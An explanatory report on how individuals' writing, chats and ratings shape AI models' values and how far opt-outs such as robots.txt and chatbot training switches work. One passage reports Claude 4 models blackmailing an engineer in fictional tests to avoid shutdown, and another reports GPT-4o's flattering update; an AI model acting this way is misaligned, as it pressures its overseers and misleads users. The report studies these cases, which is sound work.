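# Can individuals withhold their data and preferences from AI systems that learn collective values?

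## What people contribute to a model's values and what withholding can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and people ask them questions that have no purely factual answer, such as whether to keep treating a dying parent or whether a country should admit more immigrants. A model has values in the limited sense that its answers to such questions lean one way or another. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's value on a topic by asking it many questions about that topic, sorting the answers into support, neutrality and opposition, and averaging the proportions. The questions call for a stance, as in "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than a fact, as in "What is the current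 immigration rate?"

A model gets its values from web page writers, chatbot users, paid raters, and the developer's own staff, who write rules that the model learns to follow. Most of the web page writers never meant to teach a machine anything, and some contributors would rather not take part. Refusing is harder to make sense of here than with a mailing list, because the developer blends all the contributions into one model, the model also affects people who contributed nothing, and nobody can point to the part that came from a particular person.

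### From published text to a finished assistant

Developers build a model in two broad stages, the first of which, pretraining, uses by far the most text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence with its last word missing: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's predictions are almost random. Training software repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the words that really followed become more probable. The resulting model can continue any document but does not yet behave like an assistant. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe it as a document generator that reflects the biases of its data. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions in a particular manner and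 with particular values.

A nurse who has kept a public blog on end-of-life care for ten years may have contributed to a model's training data. OpenAI names public blogs and forum posts among its sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages collected by the company's own crawler, licensed and private datasets, printed works, text generated by other models, and some user data. The text totals more than ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so the blog would be a tiny share of it.

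Text like this does carry values into a model. In the clearest case, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that post-training had not covered such situations, so the models followed what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. Two results support this explanation. Misbehaviour was more frequent when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and it became rarer after further training on new stories about well-behaved AIs. If they are right, novelists who wrote about treacherous computers helped shape the conduct of a commercial product without being asked.

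The nurse also talks to a chatbot at home, sometimes about how to speak with a patient's family. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. An opt-out takes effect only if the person, or someone acting for them, declares it. Such conversations may pass on less of the nurse's own outlook than she fears. Bhatia and colleagues took one small model, Llama-3-3B, and trained copies of it to imitate example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. One set of examples, WildChat, holds real exchanges between people and an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5. The other, Alpaca, holds machine-written tasks. On immigration, the proportion of neutral answers rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat. After Alpaca it rose by only 0.01, while the proportion of supportive answers rose by 0.15. The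 researchers attribute the neutrality to GPT-3.5's habit of declining to take sides. If they are right, the model learned neutrality from the chatbot's half of the conversations, and a user who withholds her own chats would not prevent this, because other users' chats contain the same kind of replies.

In the same experiments, training on popular sets of ratings rarely changed the stances that fine-tuning had set, even though ratings seem a more direct way to convey values, since raters state preferences and developers treat them as such. The two answers in each pair tended to express nearly the same values, so choosing between them taught the model little about values. When the researchers built pairs whose answers expressed different values, the model's stances changed. A rater's influence on a model's values therefore depends on which pairs the developer shows her.

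Even simple ratings can affect a model's behavior when many users give them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this and several other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Users had rated individual replies, but the flattery also reached people who had never rated any.

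The nurse could also respond to a public consultation on what rules a model should follow, or be paid to rate a model's answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions workers on data platforms who help with "preference selection", which means choosing the better of several answers.

### How ratings become a score

Developers usually train models on such choices using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Newer pipelines add a good deal to this method, but its core is still recognisable.

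In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for the main model to imitate. Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking of K answers yielded K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or between 6 and 36. The researchers used these comparisons, known as preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the main model wrote answers to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the main model from drifting too far from where it had started.

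What connects a rater's choice to a number is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of answers A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

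Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about stopping treatment, and 60 of them prefer B. Let d be the gap r_B − r_A. The logarithm of the probability of this record is

60 · ln[1 / (1 + exp(−d))] + 40 · ln[1 / (1 + exp(d))]

and it is highest where the predicted share for B equals the observed share, 0.6. That requires exp(d) = 60/40, so d = ln(60/40) = 0.405. Putting the gap back into the formula gives A a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, as it should. Had one of the 60 stayed away, the gap would have been ln(59/40) = 0.389.

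The number leaves out most of what the raters thought. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a comparison records neither the reason for a choice nor its strength. If the nurse picked A because B dismissed the patient's wishes, and the 60 picked B because it was shorter, the gap is still 0.405. Also, 100 people don't normally judge the same pair. Most InstructGPT comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, and the reward model had to generalise from them, so a rater's choice on one prompt can alter scores on prompts the rater never saw.

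The last step can then widen the majority's lead. In the idealised solution of the training problem, the new odds of B over A equal the old odds multiplied by exp(d/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting. Start with two equally likely answers and the gap of 0.405. If β is 1, the model gives B 60 percent of the time, which mirrors the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model gives B about 98 percent of the time. The 40 dissenters did affect the score, but a user would hardly ever meet the answer they wanted. (Real training does not reach this ideal point exactly.)

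Experiments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) show a similar effect. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. One group's share of the answers in the training sets ranged from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten. On questions covered in training, the models leaned further towards the larger group than the training set did. Supervised fine-tuning alone had this effect, without any reward or penalty, so the penalty cannot be the full explanation. When the models reasoned before answering, their lean stayed close to the mix in the data.

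### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues were unusually direct about whose judgments went into their model. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They chose them using a screening test that partly measured how well candidates agreed with the researchers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

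OpenAI's researchers also shaped the contractors' choices by writing the labelling instructions and settling hard cases in a shared chat room. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unknown factors to say. The researchers suspected they had caused such hedging by telling contractors to reward humility about what one knows. If a contractor had withdrawn her ratings, that instruction would still have shaped everyone else's.

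Customers also influenced the model, because most of the prompts came from people who used OpenAI's models on a trial website. OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it could train on what they typed. For most of the project, these customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences.

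One of their tests measured how well reward models predict the choices of people who did not help train them. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of that group's choices, against 72.4 percent for contractors whose ratings the models had learned from. So if a person withholds her ratings, the system can still predict her choices nearly as well, provided that people like her take part. She loses little representation by refusing, but she also does little to keep her preferences from the developer. However, all five groups came from the same small, screened workforce, so the test doesn't show that the system would predict the choices of people whose views that workforce did not share.

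Ouyang and colleagues also say in the paper that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and they suggest models that different groups could adapt to their own values. They add that such models might still affect the wider society, and that hard decisions remain about how to ensure that all groups are represented and "can opt out of processes that may be harmful". They offer no mechanism for opting out, but their wording is broader than most later opt-outs because it covers groups and whole processes, while a privacy setting covers one person's data.

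### Values that developers write themselves

Some of a model's values come from a document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model to think and behave, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority on what it wants Claude to be. Company staff, several Claude models and other contributors wrote it, and outside reviewers gave feedback. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company starts from the principles in that document and uses signals such as users' thumbs ratings to teach its models how to apply them.

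Kutasov and colleagues show how a document of this kind gets into a model's parameters. They had language models write many texts about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that live up to it, then trained a model on these as if they were ordinary pretraining text. The rate of blackmail in the blackmail test fell from 65 to 19 percent. They also built a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Models trained on this set misbehaved in about 1 percent of the test scenarios, compared with 19 percent without the rewriting step. In a separate experiment, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. These are Anthropic's own tests of a few kinds of misconduct, mostly on small and mid-sized models, but the company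 has applied the techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

Outsiders did not supply these values as data, so they cannot withdraw them. If the nurse deleted her blog, switched off training on her chats and gave up rating, the constitution would not change. If many people did the same, the developer's own text would probably count for more. People can still try to influence the document itself, but their opportunities are limited. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to involve the public in writing such principles, and it included only people in the United States. An article in Lawfare leaves open whether outside readers of Claude's constitution will ever have real authority to amend it.

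The developer's control is also limited. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) acknowledges that no document can anticipate every value a model will express in millions of daily conversations. The models that write the training stories also learned to write from human text, so the nurse's writing may influence a story about a conscientious machine, though no one could trace it.

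### Three aims and four tests

People who withhold data or preferences may have different aims. The simplest is non-use, where the developer does not train on the person's data. A stronger aim is non-influence, where the model is the same as if the person had contributed nothing. A third is non-exposure, where the model's behaviour does not affect the person at all.

Data left out of a model's training can still influence it. Suppose a developer trained one model on the nurse's blog and leaves the blog out of the next. If the old model generates training text for the new one, the new model can inherit the old one's leanings. Liu and colleagues tested this by training small "student" models on the output of "teachers" that had a known political or social lean. The students picked up the lean even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Further training does not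 reliably remove a lean either. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set of opinions removed it, but direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, left the models close to where they had started when it used the same set.

The reverse can also happen. A developer may use the nurse's single thumbs-up among millions and end up with practically the same model it would have had without it. She has then nearly achieved non-influence, but not non-use. That may satisfy her if she objected only to her feedback's effect on the model, but not if she objected to the developer taking it.

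Individuals have largely no control over whether AI models affect them. Ouyang and colleagues count the broader population that a model may affect, directly or indirectly, among the people with a stake in it. The nurse can refuse to use any chatbot and still work from a discharge letter that a colleague drafted with one. Withholding may even be the wrong choice for someone who worries about how models will treat people like her, because she remains exposed and gives up whatever small influence she had.

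Whatever her aim, a person's refusal is meaningful only if it meets four conditions. First, she must know that her data is being used. Customers on OpenAI's trial website saw a notice each time they used the models, but a blogger gets no notice when a crawler copies her page, and a patient whose story appears in someone else's post is even less likely to find out. Second, she must be able to refuse without losing too much. A blogger who closes her blog loses her readers, and a contractor who declines to state her preferences loses the wage for that task.

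To work, a refusal must achieve the aim of the person refusing. A setting that stops a company from training on future chats may keep all of those chats out of training and still do nothing about a model that already exists.

Finally, someone must be able to check whether a refusal worked. OpenAI says that its models keep only adjusted parameters, not copies of their training text, though it also removes duplicates to lower the risk that a model repeats what it trained on. Either way, the nurse cannot search a model for her blog. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 describes its sources by type and gives their size in very broad ranges, so she can learn from it that blogs like hers may be included, but not whether hers is. She can judge for herself whether she knew of a way to refuse and could accept the consequences, but she depends on the developer's records to learn whether refusing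 worked.

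## Keeping published work out of training data

The nurse can first refuse before a developer has a copy of her blog. Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that go from page to page and download what they find. A website owner can post a notice that crawlers can read. Nearly all such notices are opt-outs, so a site without one counts as available.

### Notices that crawlers can read

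The usual notice is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website. It dates from 1994, and site owners originally used it to keep crawlers from overloading their servers. Each rule names a crawler and the pages that it should leave alone. These two lines ask GPTBot, which gathers training text for OpenAI, to stay off the whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The nurse needs a rule for each crawler, and there are many. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, list 24 names connected with AI. Three belong to OpenAI: GPTBot; ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user's question calls for them; and OAI-SearchBot, which builds a search index. Google and Apple each use one crawler for both search and AI training. Site owners can refuse only the training by blocking Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended, names that the companies recognise but no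 crawler uses. The nurse can block a crawler she doesn't know about only by blocking all crawlers, as *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out, and that also keeps her blog out of search engines.

Several newer notices name a use instead of a crawler.

| Notice | Where it sits | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule | One file per website | Visits by named crawlers, to the whole site or parts of it |
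| Content Signals (Cloudflare, 2025) | A line in robots.txt, such as `ai-train=no` | AI training or AI answers, while still allowing search |
| TDM Reservation Protocol | A file on the site, or a header or tag on a page | Text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections), down to single items |
| noai and noimageai tags (DeviantArt) | The code of a page | AI training on that page's content |
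| ai.txt (Spawning) | One file per website | AI training on the site's media |
| Opt-out registry | A central list outside the website | Training on the listed works or addresses, by developers who consult the list |

Software reads ai.txt when it downloads an image or other file, so an owner can still refuse after a dataset has listed the file's address. A robots.txt rule affects only crawler visits made after the owner adds it.

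Few sites use the alternatives to robots.txt. Liu and colleagues found the noai tag on 17 of the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined websites in five European countries. In each country, robots.txt rules and Content Signals were the main mechanism for more than 93 percent of opt-outs. The TDM Reservation Protocol, which was designed for such opt-outs, accounted for no more than 1.73 percent in any of the five.

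### Who has to obey

A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, and *Putting GenAI on Notice* adds that ignoring it is not clearly illegal. European Union law gives such notices more force. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone, including a commercial AI developer, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if rightholders have "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means for works online. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify these reservations and comply with them.

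The law is still unsettled on what counts as a reservation. According to Lawenda's review of the law up to October 2026, Germany recognises only machine-readable reservations for online works, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovakia prescribes no form. A Hamburg court remarked in 2024 that a sentence in ordinary language might be machine-readable. The appeal court called the question disputed in December 2025, and the Federal Court of Justice had not ruled by October 2026. By then, the European Commission had consulted on which protocols developers should recognise but had not published a list.

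Courts have also disagreed about robots.txt. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted it as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. In a case about a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam found a file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. On that reasoning, if the nurse named only GPTBot and a few other crawlers, she would have no valid reservation against a company she left out. As of October 2026, the EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled in *Like Company v Google Ireland* on whether training a language model involves copying and whether Article 4 applies to such training.

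### Who actually opts out

Restrictions on AI crawlers spread quickly once the crawlers had names that websites could list in robots.txt. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, these restrictions covered almost none of the tokens in major training collections in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5 percent of the tokens, and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained domains. Lawenda cites a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and others, which found restrictive rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, against 3.4 percent of a random sample. Unlike an individual blogger, a large site can employ somebody to watch for new crawlers.

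Lawenda's own study covers ordinary sites as well as large ones. In October 2026 he crawled every domain that recent Common Crawl archives recorded under the national endings of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and 3,445,751 responded. He counted a site as opting out if it refused AI training in a recognised protocol or tag, blocked a named AI crawler from the whole site, or stated a refusal in words in one of a few standard files. He did not count rules against all crawlers, because they are not specific to AI. In total 45,837 sites opted out, and the share ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic.

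He then tried to work out who had written each notice. Many websites run on a platform that generates robots.txt for its customers from a recognisable template. Lawenda compared every file with these templates and used the vendors' help pages and archived copies to learn whether each opt-out was on by default or the owner had to switch it on. Files that matched no template but were byte-for-byte identical to another site's suggested a shared plugin or a copied list. He classed the rest as individual files.

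Vendor defaults accounted for 78 percent of Czech opt-outs, 71 percent of Slovak ones, and 15 to 20 percent in the other countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak defaults come from one company, Shoptet, which runs online shops and by default allows search but refuses AI training. Without the largest single source of opt-outs, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 percent.

Blocks that vendors turn on by default reached between 60 and 95 percent of a vendor's sites. The highest share was at IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, where 95.2 percent of 2,558 shops carried the block. Options that owners must switch on reached at most 2.1 percent. The internet company Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt appeared on 0.32 to 2.09 percent of the sites it served, depending on the country, and Squarespace's AI setting was switched on for 0.19 percent of live Squarespace sites.

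These are associations, since nobody assigned websites to platforms at random. Merchants who dislike AI training may prefer a platform that blocks it, and some who leave a default alone may agree with it. Lawenda also identifies a shop's platform from the same file that carries the opt-out, so a shop that has replaced its file is not counted in its platform's total. Still, the dates fit the platform explanation well. In archived copies, the Shoptet line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026, and 23 shopkeepers are unlikely to have independently chosen the same wording within a few weeks. Controlling for platform in a statistical model cut the Czech lead over Germany from 3.24 to 0.33 percentage points.

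The 78 percent share is probably too high for the whole Czech web, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and sites that block it seldom enter its lists. Lawenda checked this with 10,000 domains drawn at random from the Slovak registry. Of those that responded, 4.30 percent opted out, compared with 2.94 percent on Common Crawl's Slovak list. Vendor defaults made up only 30 percent of the opt-outs in the random sample, and individual files made up 47 percent. Even the individual share overstates personal decisions, because 43 percent of the files classed as individual on the five national lists looked machine-generated.

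A rate of one or two percent is poor evidence that everyone else consents, because few of those who want to refuse do so. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and more than 97 percent wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. Of 38 who knew of it and had their own websites, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. On Squarespace, where blocking takes one click, 17 percent of 293 artists had turned it on. Artists have more reason than most to worry about AI, and those surveyed had volunteered to answer questions about it, so the 97 percent figure won't hold for bloggers in general.

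A platform's default is imperfect evidence of an owner's wishes, because it may record a refusal that the owner never considered. According to Lawenda, it is an open question whether the default legally counts as the owner's decision. The Hamburg appeal court treated an image agency's reservation of rights as the photographer's, but the agency held a licence under a contract with him.

### Whether crawlers obey

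To test whether AI crawlers comply with robots.txt, Liu and colleagues built two small websites and logged visits from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt file barred all crawlers, and the other's barred each AI crawler by name. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven complied, including GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file but crawled the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, although it complied in a separate test when the researchers prompted it to visit.

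Crawlers that fetch pages for chatbot users did much worse, apart from those built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant. The researchers tested 23 crawlers run by outside companies for apps in ChatGPT's store. One read the file and obeyed it, and 20 never requested it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) summarises other measurements, in which bots complied less as the rules grew stricter, many seldom checked the file, and some posed as bots with wider permissions.

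So if the nurse adds a rule before the best-known training crawlers first visit, it probably keeps them off her pages. The evidence comes from two test sites and is more than a year old. A crawler can be identified in a server log only if it gives its real name or uses a known address, and the log doesn't record what a company does with text it collected for another purpose. Liu and colleagues note that companies say they do not train directly on pages fetched for AI search, and that site owners can't verify this.

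Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, found a way to tell from outside which crawler supplied a chatbot's information. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and showed each visiting crawler different details. One crawler might be shown that Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later answers "Los Angeles", its information came through the second crawler. Ten of the 18 chatbots that gave usable answers returned details that the researchers had shown only to search engine crawlers. Six used crawlers that presented themselves as ordinary browsers.

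After two months the researchers took half of the sites offline and used robots.txt to close the other half to all crawlers. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups. They didn't necessarily break any rule, since search indexes and the chatbots' own stores held earlier copies. The experiment also tested only pages that chatbots look up while answering, not pages they were trained on. The nurse therefore can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether it trained on her blog. It could quote the blog after she has blocked it without ever having trained on it, or it may have trained on the blog and still produce nothing from it.

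Public datasets are easier to inspect. Lee and Hong (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for refusals in DataComp, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs of images and text. They found them in copyright notices, watermarks, metadata, terms of service and robots.txt, and concluded that dataset builders do not fully respect them. Hutiri and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions of items in DataComp carry copyright or do-not-scrape notices. A crawler that checks only robots.txt would miss many of these notices.

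A site owner who distrusts crawlers can set the server to block them. Liu and colleagues found that at least 14 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two Anthropic crawler names in October 2024. Cloudflare sells this blocking as a single setting, which covered 17 AI crawler names when the researchers tested it. But a server cannot block Google's crawler for training while admitting it for search, so owners who want to allow only search still need robots.txt.

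Blocking AI crawlers may also reduce a site's readership. PPC Land, citing research at Rutgers and Wharton, reports that news publishers that blocked them with robots.txt lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025), from the same two schools, examines such decisions. The effect on a personal blog may differ, but its author has no easy way to find out beforehand.

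### One nurse, three websites

Suppose the nurse also posts in a forum for hospital staff and once gave a newspaper a comment about hospice beds. She wants all of this, including her blog, kept out of training.

| Copy | Who writes the site's notice | Can she block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Her blog | She does, or her hosting service | Yes, for future visits, if the service allows it |
| Her forum posts | The forum's operator | No, though she may be able to delete them |
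| Her comment in the newspaper | The publisher | No |

She may not control robots.txt even on her own blog. Of the hosting services most popular with artists, Liu and colleagues found that only the paid version of Wix let customers edit the file directly. Squarespace offered a switch for blocking AI crawlers, Carbonmade blocked two AI crawlers for everyone, and ArtStation gave customers no control over the file. If she can edit it, she can disallow the training crawlers she knows of by name and add a Content Signals line for the rest.

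She probably holds the copyright in her forum posts, so she is the one who can make the reservation under Article 4(3), but the forum's operator writes the file that crawlers read. She could end each post with a sentence refusing AI training, though the Hamburg courts have been arguing about whether that would count in Germany. The operator may also want to let AI companies use the posts. Stack Exchange, which runs question-and-answer forums, signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI, and some of its sites then removed their rules against GPTBot.

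The newspaper's crawler rules also depend on its business. Lawenda notes that 48 percent of the top news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. Between August 2023 and October 2024, however, Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular websites that dropped explicit rules against GPTBot, many of them owned by publishers that had sold OpenAI a licence. These publishers may have used the block as a bargaining position, and nobody asks the people they have quoted before changing it. The nurse is unlikely to own any copyright in the article, so she probably can't use Article 4(3) and would have to rely on data protection law.

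Barbara Rasin, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in 2025, calls notices of this kind location-based, because they cover an address and not the work published there. An artist's notice on her own website doesn't cover the same picture on Instagram. The alternative is a work-based notice that travels with each copy, usually as metadata inside the file. But anyone can strip metadata from an image, and Rasin points out that metadata doesn't work for text at all. If a reader copies three paragraphs from the nurse's blog into a forum, no notice comes with them.

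Blocked text can still reach training data through reposts. Suppose a nurse's post exists in four places, including her own copy, and a developer's crawl has an independent one-half chance of picking up each copy. The chance that it picks up at least one is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94 percent. If she blocks her own copy, the chance is still 1 − (1/2)³, or 88 percent. Removing duplicates does not help her either, because without her copy, a repost may be the only one in the crawl, leaving the developer no duplicate to remove.

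Her posts can also reach developers through older crawls. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, so for more than half of the blog's ten years she could not have named it in her robots.txt. She could have named CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, but she had little reason to, and a rule she adds today does not delete the pages that Common Crawl has already archived. Developers also pass such material on. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) write in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that training data is "often mixed and repackaged". Its original source and terms frequently get lost in collections built from hundreds of others. A developer who finds her post in such a collection may have no record of which website it came from, let alone of the rules in that site's robots.txt.

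Finally, a reader may paste a post into a chatbot and ask for a summary. The post then becomes part of the reader's conversation, and the reader's privacy setting determines whether the company may train on it. Liu and colleagues describe a similar route for pages that a chatbot fetches itself, where a company may not train on the page directly but may train on the conversation that includes it.

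Even together, the nurse's notices protect her writing only from future visits to one website by crawlers that obey them. Her writing can still be used if it was collected earlier, copied to another site, or taken by a crawler that ignores the notices.

### Asking permission first

Hutiri and colleagues want to reverse the rule, so that no work is available for training until its owner agrees. They work at Sony AI, part of a group with large music and film businesses, and their examples reflect that interest, but much of their case also applies to a blogger. No one can find every copy of a work or contact every developer. A refusal that arrives after training does not change the model, and developers control whether refusals take effect. Copyright also normally requires permission before use. Rasin compares this with a musician who must get a licence before reusing part of another writer's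 song. Under an opt-out rule, the songwriter would have to find everyone who was borrowing from her.

Hutiri and colleagues would not be satisfied with an opt-in limited to training either, because consenting once would permit every later use of the model. They propose a second check when someone uses the model, in which software would compare each request with the conditions rightholders have set. It might allow a song in a classroom but not in an advertisement. This could work when a request names an artist or a song, but it does little for someone who doesn't want their writing to shape a model's values, because a user who asks whether to continue a parent's treatment doesn't mention the nurse's blog.

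Developers reply that training on published material is fair use and in the public interest, and that refusals deprive models of varied, high-quality text. The number of websites also supports their case. If asking permission took ten minutes per website, the 3.4 million sites that Lawenda reached would need about 574,000 hours, or about 300 years of full-time work, and his lists cover less than a third of the registered domains in any of the five countries. Developers would automate the requests, but a forum's owner cannot answer for the copyright of everyone who posts there, and many old pages have no one left to ask. Opt-outs also burden developers. Rasin argues that honouring a late one properly would mean retraining the model and replacing any synthetic text derived from the work.

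Developers are probably right that an opt-in rule would deprive them of most of the open web. The best available hint is that site owners rarely use settings they have to find for themselves. Liu and colleagues found that of 40,455 consistently popular websites, 79 had explicitly invited GPTBot, or about 0.2 percent. Owners have little reason to say yes while silence already means yes, and payment would persuade more of them. Still, if owners used a permission setting no more often than the refusal settings Lawenda measured, about 98 percent of sites would stay closed. But that inertia also weakens developers' case for treating the silence of those sites as agreement. Blocking under the present rule already skews which sites remain, since reputable news sites refuse far more often than misinformation sites.

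One way to overcome the inertia is to make website owners choose. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Lawenda considers such a prompt the best way to tie a notice to an informed decision, while a protective default reaches the most sites. Both work through whoever runs the website, so the nurse would decide for her blog, but the forum's operator and the newspaper would decide for her words on their sites.

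## Refusing training on chatbot conversations

The nurse has more control over her chatbot conversations than over her words on other people's websites, because she can change the training setting in her own account. In ChatGPT, this setting is a switch called "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it is on by default for personal accounts, including the paid Plus and Pro plans. If she turns it off, she can keep her chat history, and OpenAI promises not to train on her new conversations. It doesn't make that promise about earlier ones.

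### What each switch covers

Most large chatbots have a similar setting. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describe the settings for Claude and Gemini. Microsoft describes Copilot's on a help page, and xAI (2025) describes Grok's in an FAQ from May 2025 that may no longer be current. Meta lists people's interactions with Meta AI among its training data and doesn't mention a setting to turn this off.

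Some of these companies don't state whether they train on chats by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all did. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, September 2026) reported that most major chatbots still did.

| Chatbot, late 2026 | Switch | Default | Does refusing cover past chats? | How long the company keeps chats | What it may still use or read |
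|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from OpenAI | Data controls: "Improve the model for everyone" | On | No | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Conversations the user rates; sessions in some security programmes |
| Claude, from Anthropic | Privacy Settings: model improvement | On | Yes, for future training | Up to 5 years for training; up to 30 days after deletion | Conversations the user rates; chats flagged for safety |
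| Gemini, from Google | Gemini Apps Activity: "Keep Activity" | On | No | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the switch off | Feedback and recent chats; anonymised data; safety reviews |
| Copilot, from Microsoft | Privacy: one switch for conversations, one for voice | On | No | 18 months | Other product improvement, advertising, safety and security |
| Grok, from xAI | Data controls: "Improve the model" | Apparently on | No | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Feedback; some staff review |
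| Meta AI, from Meta | No general switch | On | No switch to apply | No fixed limit | Interactions with Meta AI |

Anthropic's setting does the most to keep old chats out of training. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, turning it off keeps both earlier and new chats out of future training, but chats already in a current training run or a finished model stay there. With the other companies' settings, the nurse has to delete old chats herself, and the companies may still keep some of them. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already stripped them of identifying details and separated them from her account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. If Google's human reviewers have read a chat, the company keeps it for up to three years even if she deletes her activity, because it no longer connects the chat with her account.

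The exception for ratings matters most for a model's values. Suppose the nurse has turned training off and asks how to tell a woman that her father is dying. The reply seems cold, so she clicks thumbs-down. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation. Anthropic may too, and it stores the conversation for up to five years. Google collects her feedback with up to 24 hours of chats, including any files in them. She may have meant only to complain, but she has given the company a judgment about how to break such news, which is more directly about values than most of what she types.

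Safety reviews are another exception. If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation, the company may use it to train models that detect misuse, even if the user has opted out of training. There is a good argument for this, since otherwise a person planning an attack could opt out of helping to detect such plans. But automated systems make mistakes, and might flag a nurse's question about dangerous doses of morphine. OpenAI has a narrower exception that lets it train on some sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity, even when the user has turned training off.

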